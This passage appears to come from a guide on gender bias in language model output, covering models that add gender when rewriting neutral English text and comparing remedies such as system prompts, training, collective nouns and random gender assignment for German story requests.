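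Models can change a user's gender-neutral wording in English too. For *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts in a journalistic or humorous style. The models changed an explicit "he" or "she" in under 5% of cases, but they often added a gender where the text had "they" or no pronoun. One rewrite turned a new neighbour, Mr. Jackson, whom the original text called "they", into a family.

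The larger weakness of copying the user's wording is that it leaves the usual default in place. A model that repeats a user's masculine *Arzt* must still choose whether to treat the doctor as a man.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ most in whether they change the wording or the people described.

| Remedy | Form | Reading | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for each language | Changes | Probably changes | More wrong genders in some languages |
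| German system prompt | Changes | Not measured | May neutralise requests about women |
| Polish training | Changes | Not measured | Weaker translation into Polish |
| Instruction to balance characters | Not measured | Changes | Can overshoot |
| Asking | Fits the answer | Fits the answer | Somebody has to know the answer |
| Several versions | Varies | Varies | Can leave out the right one |
| Following the user's wording | Keeps the user's | Leaves open | Keeps the masculine default |

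Changing the grammatical form suits texts that rarely describe a particular person, such as job advertisements. One way to do this is to replace masculine plurals with collective nouns. *GeNRe* (2025) describes a French system that does so using rules, further training or instructions. This method is little help in a story about one doctor, because a collective noun doesn't refer to an individual.

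In stories, neutral wording can work against a developer who wants more women to appear. Most of the models often avoided gender in the animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected, but almost none of the characters were female. With pictures, neutrally paraphrased prompts usually gave images that fit the request less well.

When a request for the doctor story leaves the gender open, the application could pick one at random and add "the doctor is a woman" or "the doctor is a man" before passing the request to the model. The story could then use ordinary German, and the developer could set the share of women directly instead of relying on an instruction to be balanced.

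None of these studies tried this, and it would not be foolproof. The software would have to recognise when a user has already specified a gender, which is difficult with *einen Arzt*. The model would also have to use the gender it was given. The small, old models that wrote the French cover letters sometimes ignored a feminine *diplômée*, so a developer should first measure how often a current model does the same.
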